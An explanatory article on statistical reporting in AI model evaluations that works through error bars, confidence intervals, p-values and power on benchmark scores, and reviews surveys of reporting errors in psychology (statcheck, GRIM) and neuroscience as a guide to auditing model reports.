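# Statistical reporting in AI evaluations: how often it goes wrong and whether audits before publication would help

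## What a reported result should tell the reader

Statistical reporting means stating, next to a result, how its authors computed it and how uncertain it is. Medicine and psychology have had written rules for this for years. *High Impact = High Statistical Standards?* (2013) quotes guidelines in which the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors asks authors to present findings with "appropriate indicators of measurement error or uncertainty (such as confidence intervals)". Researchers in these fields have also counted the statistical errors in published articles for decades, and a few have run experiments on catching errors before publication.

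When OpenAI, Anthropic or Google releases a model, it publishes scores from tests of what the model can do, including whether it could help someone make a weapon. Companies cite these scores to support claims about how risky a model is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that many of the documents containing the scores lack basic information about how the developer ran the tests and what the results were. Whether a check before publication would help depends on what goes wrong, and understanding that takes a little statistics.

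### Two models and 400 questions

Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which developers score AI models, often questions with a known right answer. Suppose a developer runs two models on a benchmark of 400 questions. Model A gets 328 right (82%) and Model B gets 316 right (79%). The developer prints A's score in bold and announces that A is the better model. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024), a researcher at Anthropic, describes it as industry practice to put the highest score in bold, often without testing whether the lead could be luck.

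A got twelve more of these 400 questions right, and no statistical test is needed to establish that. But a reader usually wants to know how good the models are at questions of this kind, and the benchmark's makers could have written others. Miller therefore treats the 400 as a random draw from a very large imaginary pool. Another draw of 400 would have produced somewhat different scores. The standard error estimates how much scores would vary between draws, expressed as a standard deviation.

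The formula takes only a few steps. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let p be the share of the whole pool that the model would get right. The average value of one answer is then p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that average, is p(1−p)² + (1−p)p², which simplifies to p(1−p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and taking the square root brings the result back to the scale of the score:

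standard error = √(p(1−p)/n)

Since p is unknown, the formula uses the observed score instead. For model A, it gives √(0.82 × 0.18 / 400) = 0.0192, or about 1.9 percentage points. For model B, it gives √(0.79 × 0.21 / 400) = 0.0204, or about 2.0 points.

With a few hundred questions, the scores from repeated draws would form roughly a bell curve around the true value, and 95% of them would fall within 1.96 standard errors of it. A 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 1.96 standard errors below the observed score to 1.96 above. The interval for the gap between the models uses the standard error of the difference. If the two scores are independent, their variances add, so this standard error is √(1.92² + 2.04²) = 2.80 points.

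| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 82% | 1.9 points | 78.2% to 85.8% |
| Model B | 79% | 2.0 points | 75.0% to 83.0% |
| A minus B | 3 points | 2.8 points | −2.5 to +8.5 points |

A's lead is 3 points, plus or minus about 5.5. The data fit a world in which A is 8 points better, and they also fit one in which B is slightly ahead. (Since both models answered the same questions, the scores are not really independent, and a question-by-question comparison would usually give a narrower interval.)

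The "95%" describes the method. If many researchers each drew 400 questions and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value, provided the assumptions held. This does not mean that model A's true score has a 95% chance of lying between 78.2% and 85.8%. Even professionals misinterpret these intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews a survey that put six false statements about an interval to 562 Dutch students and researchers. About 2% recognised all six as false, though other researchers have since criticised the questionnaire.

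Error bars, the thin lines that mark uncertainty on a bar chart, can also mislead readers, because some extend 1.96 standard errors in each direction and others only one. A bar of one standard error covers the true value only about 68% of the time. In the example, such bars would run from 80.1% to 83.9% for A and from 77.0% to 81.0% for B, overlapping by less than one point, while the 95% intervals overlap by almost five. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, finds that AI developers who draw error bars mostly use one standard error and often fail to label them. A short description of the bars would fix this. A checklist for conference papers, reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), calls for authors to state what variation the bars capture, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation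 or a standard error.

A score also depends on chance in the model's answers. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. The formula already includes this variation, but a developer can reduce it by asking every question several times and averaging the results. In an example from Miller, where the questions are spread evenly from impossible to trivial, asking twice cuts the variance of the score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. More repetition can never cut it by more than two thirds, because the score still depends on which questions the benchmark happens to include. Counting four answers to each of 400 questions as 1,600 independent questions would be a mistake, because it would halve the standard error without adding any new questions. A reader who wants to judge the 82% therefore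 needs both the number of questions and the number of runs.

### p-values, power and many comparisons

A p-value gives much the same information in another form. Here it is the probability that, if the two models were equally good, a draw of 400 questions would still produce a gap of 3 points or more in either direction. The gap is 3/2.8 = 1.07 standard errors wide, and on a bell curve a gap at least that large turns up about 28% of the time, so p = 0.28. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if p is 0.05 or less, and 0.28 is far above that threshold.

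In *The ASA Statement on p-Values*, the American Statistical Association's guidance, Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) explain that a p-value is a statement about data, given a hypothesis, and not the probability of the hypothesis. The 28% is therefore not the chance that the models are equally good, nor is there a 72% chance that A is better, because the calculation assumes that the models are equal. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) add in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation also depends on other assumptions, for instance that the questions were drawn at random and that the developer didn't pick this benchmark because A happened to do well on it. A small p-value may mean that the models differ, or that one of these other assumptions failed.

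Many readers skip the calculation and check whether two intervals overlap, which can mislead. Greenland and colleagues give the example of intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap even though a direct test of the difference gives p = 0.03. A safer rule of thumb is to check whether one interval contains the other result's estimate. If it does, as A's interval contains B's 79%, the difference is not significant at the 0.05 level when calculated on the same assumptions.

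A result of p = 0.28 does not show that the models are about equal, because the study may have had too little statistical power. Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Suppose A really is 3 points better across the whole pool. With a standard error of 2.8 points, an observed gap has to reach about 5.5 points to count as significant, so the study has only about a 19% chance of detecting the improvement. If it does detect it, it will exaggerate it, since any gap large enough to be significant is at least nearly double the true one.

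The developer in the example would need around 2,700 questions to detect a 3-point difference 80% of the time, a common target. Miller calculates 969 for the same difference by comparing the models question by question and assuming no randomness in the answers, and suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000.

Running more significance tests also raises the chance of a false positive. At the 0.05 level, a test of two equally good models has a 1 in 20 chance of finding a significant difference. A developer who compares such models on 20 independent benchmarks has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one significant result. If the announcement features that benchmark and omits the other 19, readers see a small p-value that is almost no evidence of a real difference. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 comparisons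 would have to reach p = 0.0025. The correction makes real differences harder to detect, and outsiders can apply it only if they know about all 20 comparisons. Wasserstein and Lazar therefore ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored and every p-value they computed. They also point out that the same problem arises without formal tests whenever someone looks over a set of results and then chooses which to show.

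### A wrong number, a wrong analysis, a missing fact

It helps to separate three faults that people tend to call "bad statistics", because different people can catch them with different materials.

Sometimes a reported number is wrong. Suppose a developer reports that model A scored 82.1% on 400 questions, each asked once. That score is impossible, because 328 correct answers make 82.0% and 329 make 82.25%. A reader can find the mistake with simple arithmetic, without seeing any data, but cannot tell whether the cause is a typing error or something worse.

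An analysis can also have correct arithmetic but use a formula that doesn't fit the data. Miller found an example in the technical report on Llama 3, a family of models from Meta. The report computes every standard error from p(1−p), the formula for answers that are either right or wrong, even on tests that award partial credit. If all 400 answers on a test earned half credit, the scores would not vary, but the formula would give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Partial credit therefore tends to make the Llama 3 confidence intervals too wide. Miller expects the intervals to be too narrow on reading tests, because several questions are about the same passage and so are not independent. Catching such errors requires someone who knows how the test works, and measuring their effect usually requires the scores on individual questions.

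Another fault is under-reporting, where every printed number may be correct but the reader lacks something needed to judge the result. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared what three developers disclosed about versions of the same virology test. Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for Gemini 2.5 Pro but no scores for human experts. OpenAI and Anthropic, reporting on o3 and Claude Opus 4, gave the human scores but no intervals. A checklist makes these gaps easy to spot. They matter partly because they hide other faults. A reader can't recompute a standard error without the number of questions, or tell whether the formula fits without a description of the scoring.

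### Model reports and who checks them

All three of those developers published their results in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which a developer issues with a new model to describe its tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, covers biological and chemical risks, cyberattack, the model's behaviour as an autonomous agent and other topics. The idea goes back to a 2019 proposal by Mitchell and colleagues. According to *EvalCards* (2025), their template does not prescribe how to link each capability to the benchmark, prompts and scoring behind it. Developers write these reports about their own products, though outsiders contribute to some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive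 behaviour.

Some of the most consequential numbers in a model report come from dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could seriously help someone cause harm, for example through biology or cyberattacks. McCaslin and colleagues describe them as a key component of the companies' own safety policies and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Because a low score is good news on these tests, the worry is that chance could hide a real gain in capability, instead of the usual worry that it could produce a false one. If models A and B had been answering questions about growing viruses, a test with 19% power would give the reassuring result "no significant increase over the previous model" four times out of five even if the new model really were 3 points more capable. Some of these tests have far fewer than 400 questions. Reed and colleagues mention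 one in the Claude Opus 4 report with 33, on which a score of 80% would have a standard error of about 7 points.

In most sciences, such claims would first go through journal peer review, in which an editor sends the manuscript to independent experts and can demand changes or reject it. Model reports often look like scientific preprints but normally skip this stage, mainly for lack of time. Developers produce the reports on what McCaslin and colleagues call "aggressive commercial schedules", and the teams that run and review the tests are often under intense time pressure. A review lasting months would either delay the product or arrive too late to affect the release. Secrecy is another obstacle, since a full account of a bioweapons test could help someone build a weapon. However, a developer could show the sensitive parts to an independent body and publish that body's statement.

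Some reports on language models do get peer reviewed. In September 2025 *Nature* published a paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model that its developer had released that January. According to *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, admirers hailed it as the first mainstream large language model to pass peer review, but its author still went on to publish a critique of the paper's methodological rigour. *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), a *Nature* editorial, argued for more such papers. Outside researchers had earlier reviewed a model report on their own initiative. *Peer review of GPT-4 technical report and systems card* (Gallifant, Fiske and colleagues, 2024) appeared in a medical journal ten months after OpenAI released the model.

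A statistical audit is a check of reported statistics, before publication, by someone who did not produce them. It would be a smaller undertaking than full peer review. It is also much narrower than what people in AI policy often mean by "audit"; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), for instance, is about outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices. The auditor works from the developer's existing scores, whereas an outside tester puts questions to model A and obtains new ones. The auditor recomputes the 82% and its standard error, checks whether the formula suits the scoring, and finds out how many other benchmarks the developer ran but left out. None of this requires access to the model.

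For the same reason, a result can pass an audit and still be worth very little. The 400 questions may measure the wrong skill, or the developer may have done a poor job of elicitation, which means choosing the prompts, tools and computing budget that bring out a model's best performance. In either case, the 82%, plus or minus 3.8 points, would still be calculated correctly. Fuller documentation has a similar limit. McCaslin and colleagues state that their proposed standard for model reports covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for collecting evaluation records, warns that developers may pass off complete paperwork as proof of a rigorous evaluation.

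## Inconsistent p-values in psychology papers

Wrong numbers are the easiest of these faults to count, because psychologists usually report their test results in a form that anyone can recompute. Authors who follow the style guide of the American Psychological Association (APA) report a test statistic, its degrees of freedom and a p-value, as in t(28) = 2.14, p = .04. The t is an observed difference divided by its standard error, much like the 1.07 in the comparison of models A and B. The 28 is the degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size. Comparing two groups of 15 people would give 28. The t and the degrees of freedom determine the p-value. If the recomputed p-value differs from the printed one, either one of the three numbers is wrong or the authors adjusted one without adjusting the others.

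In *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) recomputed more than a quarter of a million p-values. They ran 30,717 articles from eight psychology journals through statcheck, a free program that two of them had written.

### How statcheck works

The program converts an article to plain text, extracts the test results, recomputes each p-value and compares it with the printed one.

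Some publishers insert signs such as < and = as images, which disappear when a PDF is converted to plain text. Nuijten and colleagues avoided this problem by using only articles available as web pages.

Statcheck extracts results for five common test statistics (t, F, r, χ² and Z) when they are reported in exact APA form. It skips "F(2, 70) = 4.48, MSE = 6.61, p < .02" because the MSE comes between the statistic and the p-value. It also skips most tables because their degrees of freedom tend to be in the caption, not next to each result.

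The recomputation uses standard formulas and assumes a two-tailed test, which counts differences in either direction. A one-tailed test counts only differences in the direction the researchers predicted, and if the result goes that way, its p-value is half the two-tailed value. When a p-value doesn't match, statcheck searches the whole article for the words "one-tailed", "one-sided" or "directional". If it finds one and the halved p-value fits, it accepts the result.

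The comparison has to allow for rounding. Suppose an article reports t(28) = 2.0, p < .05. A t of exactly 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives p = .055, which is above .05. But the reported t may be rounded from any value between 1.95 and 2.05, and the corresponding p-values run from .0613 down to .0498. Since part of this range is below .05, statcheck treats the result as consistent.

If no value in the range fits, the program marks an inconsistency. If the printed p-value is significant at the 0.05 level and the recomputed one is not, or the reverse, it marks a decision inconsistency, which Nuijten and colleagues call a gross inconsistency. A decision inconsistency doesn't prove that the paper's conclusion is wrong. In an example from the survey, someone types F(2, 56) = 1.203, p < .001 when the correct statistic is 12.03. The p-value and the conclusion are right, but the printed statistic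 doesn't match the p-value. According to the program's manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, statcheck only detects whether a set of numbers is consistent.

### What the survey found

Statcheck could read at least one result in 16,695 articles, just over half of the total. These articles yielded 258,105 results, with a median of 11 per article. Of these p-values, 9.7% were inconsistent and 1.4% were decision inconsistencies. Among the articles with readable results, 49.6% had at least one inconsistent p-value and 12.9% had at least one decision inconsistency.

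The two sets of figures differ mostly because an article with more tests has more chances to get one wrong. The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* had the largest share of articles with an inconsistency (57.6%) because its articles contained many tests, 23 on average. The average share of inconsistent p-values within its articles, 9.0%, was among the lowest. The *Journal of Applied Psychology* had the smallest share of articles with an inconsistency (33.6%) but the highest rate of decision inconsistencies per article, at 2.5% of p-values. A ranking of journals by carelessness would therefore depend heavily on the measure.

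Nuijten and colleagues also checked whether errors had become more common, because an earlier, much smaller study had found an increase. Five of the journals, all published by the APA, had usable articles for the whole period from 1985 to 2013. In these, the share of inconsistent p-values within articles stayed level or fell. The share of articles with at least one inconsistency rose in two of the five, but the average number of tests per article in those two also rose, from around 10–15 to about 30.

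Most of the inconsistencies were small. *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm* (Schmidt, 2016) summarises a 2015 blog post in which Daniël Lakens reanalysed the data. Lakens traced most of the mismatches to copying errors, "<" written for "=", very small p-values printed as .000, and tests the program failed to recognise. These problems would matter little to a reader who wants to know whether an effect is real. The one-in-eight figure is more worrying. The claim that "half of all psychology papers contain errors" is roughly true of these journals, but it makes the problem sound worse than it is.

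Decision inconsistencies were more common among p-values presented as significant (1.56%) than among those presented as nonsignificant (0.97%). Because psychologists report far more significant results, these rates imply roughly 3,100 results wrongly presented as significant and about 500 wrongly presented as nonsignificant. Nuijten and colleagues offer several explanations. Some researchers may round p-values down on purpose, which about a fifth of psychologists in an earlier survey admitted to having done. Others may double-check disappointing results but not welcome ones. Or the errors may be evenly distributed in manuscripts, with journals more willing to accept those that claim an effect. The study's data can't separate these explanations, and the comparison of rates is rough, because an error is much more likely to move a p-value of .06 across the significance threshold than one of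 .78. In dangerous-capability evaluations, the welcome result is usually no difference, so selective double-checking would favour errors that make a result look nonsignificant.

Researchers have since found similar or somewhat lower rates elsewhere. Etemady and Roettger found at least one inconsistent p-value in 49% of linguistics articles that used significance tests (*Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental linguistics*). Nuijten and Polanin (2020) checked 87 meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies, and found an inconsistency in 39.1% and a decision inconsistency in 8% (*statcheck*). In experimental philosophy, Colombo, Duev and colleagues (2018) found corresponding rates of 38.7% and 6.4% (*Statistical reporting inconsistencies in experimental philosophy*). They also read the 11 articles with decision inconsistencies and found that the affected p-values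 concerned the studies' central hypotheses. Nuijten and colleagues could not do this for 2,150 articles, so nobody knows how many of the psychology errors affected a main finding rather than a side check.

All these studies used statcheck, so they would share any systematic error in the program.

### Comparing the program with people

Nuijten and colleagues tested statcheck on 49 articles that Wicherts, Bakker and Molenaar had checked by hand for an earlier study.

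| | By hand | statcheck |
|---|---|---|
| Results read | 1,148 | 775 (67.5%) |
| Inconsistent p-values | 49 (4.3%) | 56 (7.2%) |
| Decision inconsistencies | 10 (0.9%) | 8 (1.0%) |

The program missed about a third of the results. Of these, 201 had an effect size or similar figure between the statistic and the p-value, and another 150 were in tables. These omissions would bias the survey if errors were more or less common in the missed results than in the rest, but Nuijten and colleagues saw no sign of such a difference.

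Statcheck flagged 7.2% of the results it read, while the human checkers found errors in only 4.3%. Nuijten and colleagues trace the excess to two causes. Eleven flags came from p-values printed as .000, which is how statistical software displays very small values. Statcheck counts these as errors because a p-value can't be exactly zero, but the human checkers accepted them. Eleven more came from results that researchers had corrected for multiple testing. Without these 22 flags, 34 of the 775 results remain flagged, or 4.4%, almost the same as the rate by hand.

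The 9.7% in the large survey therefore probably overestimates the rate of real mistakes, though 49 articles are too few to show by how much. The figures per article are better supported. Checking by hand, Wicherts and his co-authors found at least one inconsistency in 53.1% of the 49 articles and at least one decision inconsistency in 14.3%, slightly more than statcheck found in the full sample.

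### The dispute over corrected p-values

Statcheck can wrongly flag p-values that researchers have corrected for multiple testing. Suppose a study runs three tests, and one gives t(28) = 2.50, p = .019. The researchers can compare this p-value with a stricter threshold, 0.05 divided by 3, as in the Bonferroni correction for the 20 benchmarks. Or they can keep the threshold at 0.05 and multiply the p-value by 3, which gives .056. The result is not significant either way. But if the paper reports t(28) = 2.50, p = .056, statcheck recomputes the p-value as .019 and marks a decision inconsistency.

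Thomas Schmidt, a psychologist at the University of Kaiserslautern, found a related problem in statcheck's reports on two of his papers. In 2016 a researcher had run statcheck on a large number of published articles and posted the reports on PubPeer, where readers comment on papers, mostly anonymously. Schmidt's experiments measured the same people repeatedly, and such data often violate an assumption of the usual F test. A standard remedy, the Huynh-Feldt correction, lowers the degrees of freedom and so raises the p-value. Researchers customarily print the corrected p-value next to the original degrees of freedom. Schmidt had reported F(3, 21) = 3.37, p = .053, but statcheck did not account for the correction and computed p = .038.

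The program flagged 35 results across the two papers. Schmidt checked them and found five real mistakes, none of which changed whether a result was significant. The other 30 were false alarms, including a χ² that the program had misread as a statistic named "2". He also pointed out that the program can miss errors. A paper that omits a necessary correction will pass, because its uncorrected p-values match their test statistics. He suggested that researchers who were boasting on Twitter about their clean reports perhaps had reason to worry.

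The German Psychological Society (DGP, 2016) objected that nobody knew how many false alarms statcheck produced, and asked researchers to stop using it in articles and on PubPeer until someone found out. In *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* (2016), the researcher who had made the PubPeer postings accepted that statcheck makes mistakes and was already rescanning the articles with a newer version.

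How much this affects the survey depends on how common corrections are. Nuijten and colleagues searched their 30,717 articles for the word "Bonferroni" and found it in only 96, or 0.3%. "Huynh-Feldt" appeared in nine, or 0.03%. Schmidt found both figures hard to believe. In his own collection of about 800 papers, 7.6% contained "Bonferroni". Two of the 49 hand-checked articles used the Huynh-Feldt correction, and the chance of that would be about 1 in 10,000 if the true rate were 0.03%. Schmidt admits that his collection isn't a random sample, but the Huynh-Feldt calculation doesn't depend on it.

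In *The validity of the tool “statcheck” in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), the program's creators conceded that corrections were more common than they had first estimated, and that results with the repeated-measures correction contained numerous inconsistencies. They maintained, however, that corrections did not explain the high error rates in psychology. They also reported that the program caught between 85.3% and 100% of real inconsistencies, depending on the settings, and correctly passed between 96% and 100% of consistent results.

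Schmidt concluded from the same data that statcheck caught only 52% of the inconsistencies. He counted 29 correct flags, 19 false alarms and an estimated 27 misses among 1,120 results. He and statcheck's creators disagree mainly about which results belong in the denominator. Schmidt included 435 results that statcheck never read and counted the errors he expected among them as misses. If only five of the 27 misses were among results that the program did read, it caught 29 of 34, or 85.3%, which matches the bottom of the creators' range. Nuijten herself wrote on the LSE Impact Blog (2018) that statcheck detects roughly 60% of results.

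Schmidt's figure is useful to an editor who wants to know what proportion of a manuscript's errors statcheck will find. For someone reading a statcheck report, the proportion of flags that were correct is more useful, and in his data it was 29 of 48, or about 60%. Consistent results far outnumber inconsistent ones, so a program that wrongly flags only a small share of them can still raise many false alarms. A person therefore has to check every flag before anyone calls it an error, as Nuijten and colleagues recommended from the start. Authors can make this easier by following Nuijten and Polanin's advice to apply the Bonferroni correction to the threshold instead of the p-value, and to report corrected degrees of freedom along with the corrected p-value.

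### Results that the program never sees

In *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker*, Ingmar Böschen (2024), a psychologist at the University of Hamburg, argues that the program's main defect is the number of results it ignores without warning. He tested it on 187 short test results that he had made up. A semicolon instead of a comma before the p-value, square brackets around the degrees of freedom, or an extra space was enough to make it miss a result. Typing errors often break the pattern the program requires, so it will miss some of the errors it is meant to catch. It also misidentified tests. When he replaced the name of the statistic with arbitrary letters, it read 43 of the 52 variants as χ² tests.

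Böschen recommends that nobody use statcheck. He discloses that he wrote a rival program, get.stats. His made-up examples show which formats cause failures, but not how often authors use them. Some evidence on frequency comes from *Evaluation of JATSdecoder as an automated text extraction tool for statistical results*, an earlier paper in which Böschen (2021) ran both programs on about 56,000 articles. get.stats found results with a checkable p-value in 44% of the articles, and statcheck in 19%. About a fifth of the difference came from four journals whose files lost their < and = signs in conversion, so statcheck found almost nothing in them. About two thirds came from *PLoS One* and *Frontiers in Psychology*, two open-access journals that were also in the survey by Nuijten and colleagues. In *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*, where the conversion worked and authors mostly followed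 APA style, the figures were 90% for get.stats and 88% for statcheck.

So the program works reasonably well on articles that follow APA style and convert cleanly, and badly on much else. The five APA journals, which follow that style, supplied more than three quarters of the survey's results, so this criticism applies less to the survey than to the everyday use of statcheck. Some journals now run the program on manuscripts before publication, and Böschen warns that a paper can pass because its results are in a format that statcheck doesn't recognise. An editor who sees no flags therefore needs to know how many results the program read.

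### Means that cannot exist

Many articles also report means, which allow an even simpler check that needs no test statistic. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced this check, whose name stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Suppose 20 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the article reports a mean of 3.47. The answers are whole numbers, so their total must be one too. A total of 69 gives a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50. No total gives 3.47, so something in the report is wrong.

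With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings can occur, so a random error in the decimals has about an 80% chance of producing an impossible mean. The test gets weaker as the sample grows, and with 100 or more people it can't detect anything because every mean with two decimals is possible.

Brown and Heathers applied the GRIM test, which checks whether a reported mean of whole-number data is possible given the sample size, to 260 recent articles from leading psychology journals. Only 71 met the test's requirements. Of these, 36 contained at least one apparently impossible mean, and 16 contained several. They requested the data behind 21 of the articles and received them for nine, all of which had reporting problems. The other 12 requests failed, so readers still can't tell what went wrong in those articles.

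A mean that seems impossible doesn't prove misconduct, and it may not even be an error. A mean of 3.47 is possible if one of the 20 people skipped the question, because 66 divided by 19 rounds to 3.47. It is also possible if the researchers averaged three questions for each person, because there are then 60 answers, and 208 divided by 60 rounds to 3.47. Anyone who uses the test has to know how many whole-number answers went into the mean. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026), a preprint, collects cases from PubPeer and journal debates in which critics misapplied the test.

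GRIM suits AI benchmarks better than statcheck does, because a benchmark score is often the mean of many ones and zeros. The 82.1% on 400 questions is impossible for the same reason as the 3.47. The 33-question biology test in the Claude Opus 4 report has only 34 possible scores if each question is asked once and marked right or wrong. But if the developer asks each of the 400 questions four times and averages the results, 82.1% becomes possible, because 1,313 right answers out of 1,600 is 82.06%. A reader who doesn't know the number of runs can't apply the test.

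### Errors that leave the numbers consistent

Both checks test only whether the printed numbers contradict each other, so they can't detect a mistake that researchers made before computing those numbers. If a scoring script marks wrong answers as right, the score, standard error and p-value will all be wrong but consistent with each other. The same is true if researchers invent data and then analyse them correctly. A test that treats several measurements of one person as if they came from different people also gives a p-value that matches its test statistic.

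These checks also cannot detect what authors leave out. If a developer compares two equally good models on 20 benchmarks and publishes only the result with p = .03, statcheck will confirm the .03. Papers that report less also give the checks less to test. Statcheck could not check a table of benchmark scores with the highest in bold, because such a table contains no test statistics or p-values.

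## Wrong analyses in neuroscience papers

A paper can report every test correctly and still draw a conclusion that the tests don't support. Two errors of this kind are common in neuroscience. Some researchers claim that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not. Others treat clustered data, such as measurements of many cells from the same animal, as if every observation were independent. Statcheck can't detect either error, and finding them takes a reader who understands the experiment. The surveys of these errors therefore cover only hundreds of articles, while statcheck covered tens of thousands.

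### Significant in one group but not in the other

*The difference between "significant" and "not significant" is not itself statistically significant* (Gelman and Stern, 2006) describes a common error, which is to conclude that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other is not. In its example, one study estimates an effect of 25 and another an effect of 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first effect is significantly different from zero (p = .012) and the second is not (p = .32). But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of about 14, so it is not statistically significant.

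A direct test of the difference, however, shows that the two effects could easily be equal. The difference is 15, and because the studies are independent, its standard error is √(10² + 10²) = 14.1. The difference is therefore only 1.06 standard errors from zero (p = .29).

Born (2019), in *Banishing “Black/White Thinking”*, uses these numbers to teach neuroscientists at Harvard. He presents them as results for two drugs that help sick mice stay on a rotating rod, and asks whether the first drug is significantly better than the second. The vast majority of each class votes yes.

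The error can occur even when the p-values are far from the threshold. A post on Gelman's blog, *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), compares p = .005, which most researchers would call strong evidence, with p = .2, which they would ignore. If the two values come from identical experiments, the estimates differ by about 1.1 standard errors (p = .28).

Someone comparing AI models could make the same mistake. Suppose an older model scores 75% on the 400-question benchmark. Model A's 82% is a significant improvement on that score (p = .016), but model B's 79% is not (p = .18). A developer might announce that A is better than B because only A's improvement is significant. But the direct comparison of A and B still gives p = .28.

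Calin-Jageman and Cumming describe a well-known case in *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* (2019). Researchers gave people oxytocin, a hormone, and had them play one game that involved trust and another that involved only risk. Oxytocin significantly affected how much money people transferred in the trust game (p = .04, one-tailed) but not in the risk game (p = .98). The researchers concluded that oxytocin specifically affects trust, without testing whether its effects in the two games differed.

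Statisticians call the missing test a test for an interaction, because it examines whether the effect of one factor (the hormone) depends on another (the game). Nieuwenhuis, Forstmann and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Erroneous analyses of interactions in neuroscience*, counted how often neuroscientists leave it out. They read 513 articles from 2009 and 2010 whose abstracts mentioned behaviour, cognitive function or brain imaging. These were all such articles in four journals and in every fourth issue of *The Journal of Neuroscience*. In 157 of the articles, the authors compared effects in a way that could have led to the error. They tested the interaction in 78 of these and made the error at least once in the other 79.

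| Journal | Articles read | Tested the interaction | Made the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature* | 34 | 3 | 7 |
| *Science* | 45 | 9 | 11 |
| *Nature Neuroscience* | 117 | 17 | 16 |
| *Neuron* | 106 | 13 | 15 |
| *The Journal of Neuroscience* | 211 | 36 | 30 |

The numbers for *Nature* and *Science* are too small to rank the journals, but a famous journal clearly offers little protection against the error. In another 120 articles on cellular and molecular neuroscience, Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found at least 25 with the error and none that used the correct test.

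Nieuwenhuis and colleagues don't think all of these papers reached wrong conclusions. Some of the faulty comparisons were minor parts of a paper, and in about a third of the papers with errors, the interaction would clearly have been significant. In the other two thirds, there wasn't enough information to tell. The researchers illustrate the difficulty with invented graphs of repeated measurements of the same animals, where ordinary error bars don't show how strongly the measurements are correlated. A reader who has two independent effects and their standard errors can do the missing test in a minute, but for repeated measurements an auditor would usually need the data.

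Nieuwenhuis and colleagues suggest that journals' space limits may discourage authors from reporting interactions. They also suspect that some researchers compare significance levels because the interaction was not significant. In that case, the authors already have the result that contradicts their claim, and an auditor could ask for it.

The error is especially common in brain imaging, where researchers use maps that colour the places with statistically significant activity. In *Confidence Intervals for fMRI Activation Maps* (2013), researchers showed such a map to 35 undergraduates, and 83% believed that one location was significantly more active than another, although the map could not show this. The researchers then gave 17 students the option "Can't tell with confidence", and 94% still rated the difference very likely.

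### How much 200 cells are worth

Treating clustered data as independent makes a study look larger than it is. Suppose a researcher measures 20 cells from each of 10 animals. Cells from the same animal tend to resemble each other, so the 200 measurements contain less information than measurements of 200 cells from different animals would.

How many fewer depends on the number of cells per animal, m, and on the intracluster correlation, r, which is the correlation between two cells from the same animal. It equals the share of the total variance that comes from differences between animals. If each cell has variance σ², the sum of m cells from one animal has variance mσ² + m(m−1)rσ². The second term is there because cells from the same animal tend to be high or low together. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the animal's average:

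variance of the average = (σ²/m) × [1 + (m−1)r]

If the cells were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. The true variance is larger by the factor in square brackets, called the design effect. With m = 20 and r = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 200 cells carry about as much information as 200/6.7 ≈ 30 independent ones.

Measuring more cells per animal barely helps. With 1,000 cells from each of the 10 animals, the 10,000 measurements would be worth only about 33 independent ones. Adding ten more animals with 20 cells each would raise the effective sample size from 30 to 60. Repeatedly asking an AI model the same benchmark questions has a similar limit.

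Now suppose the researcher gives 10 animals a drug that does nothing, leaves a second group untreated, and compares all the cells with an ordinary t-test. The test treats the 200 cells in each group as independent, so its standard error is too small by a factor of √6.7, or about 2.6. A difference that appears to be 1.96 standard errors, the cutoff for significance, is really only 0.76. Chance produces a difference at least that large about 45% of the time, compared with the intended false positive rate of 5%.

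*A solution to dependency* (Aarts, Verhage and colleagues, 2014) looked for clustered data in 314 articles on molecular, cellular and developmental neuroscience. The articles were published in *Science*, *Nature*, *Cell*, *Nature Neuroscience* and *Neuron* in 2012 or the first half of 2013. At least 53% of them had clustered data. Among those that gave the number of observations per cluster, the median was 13.

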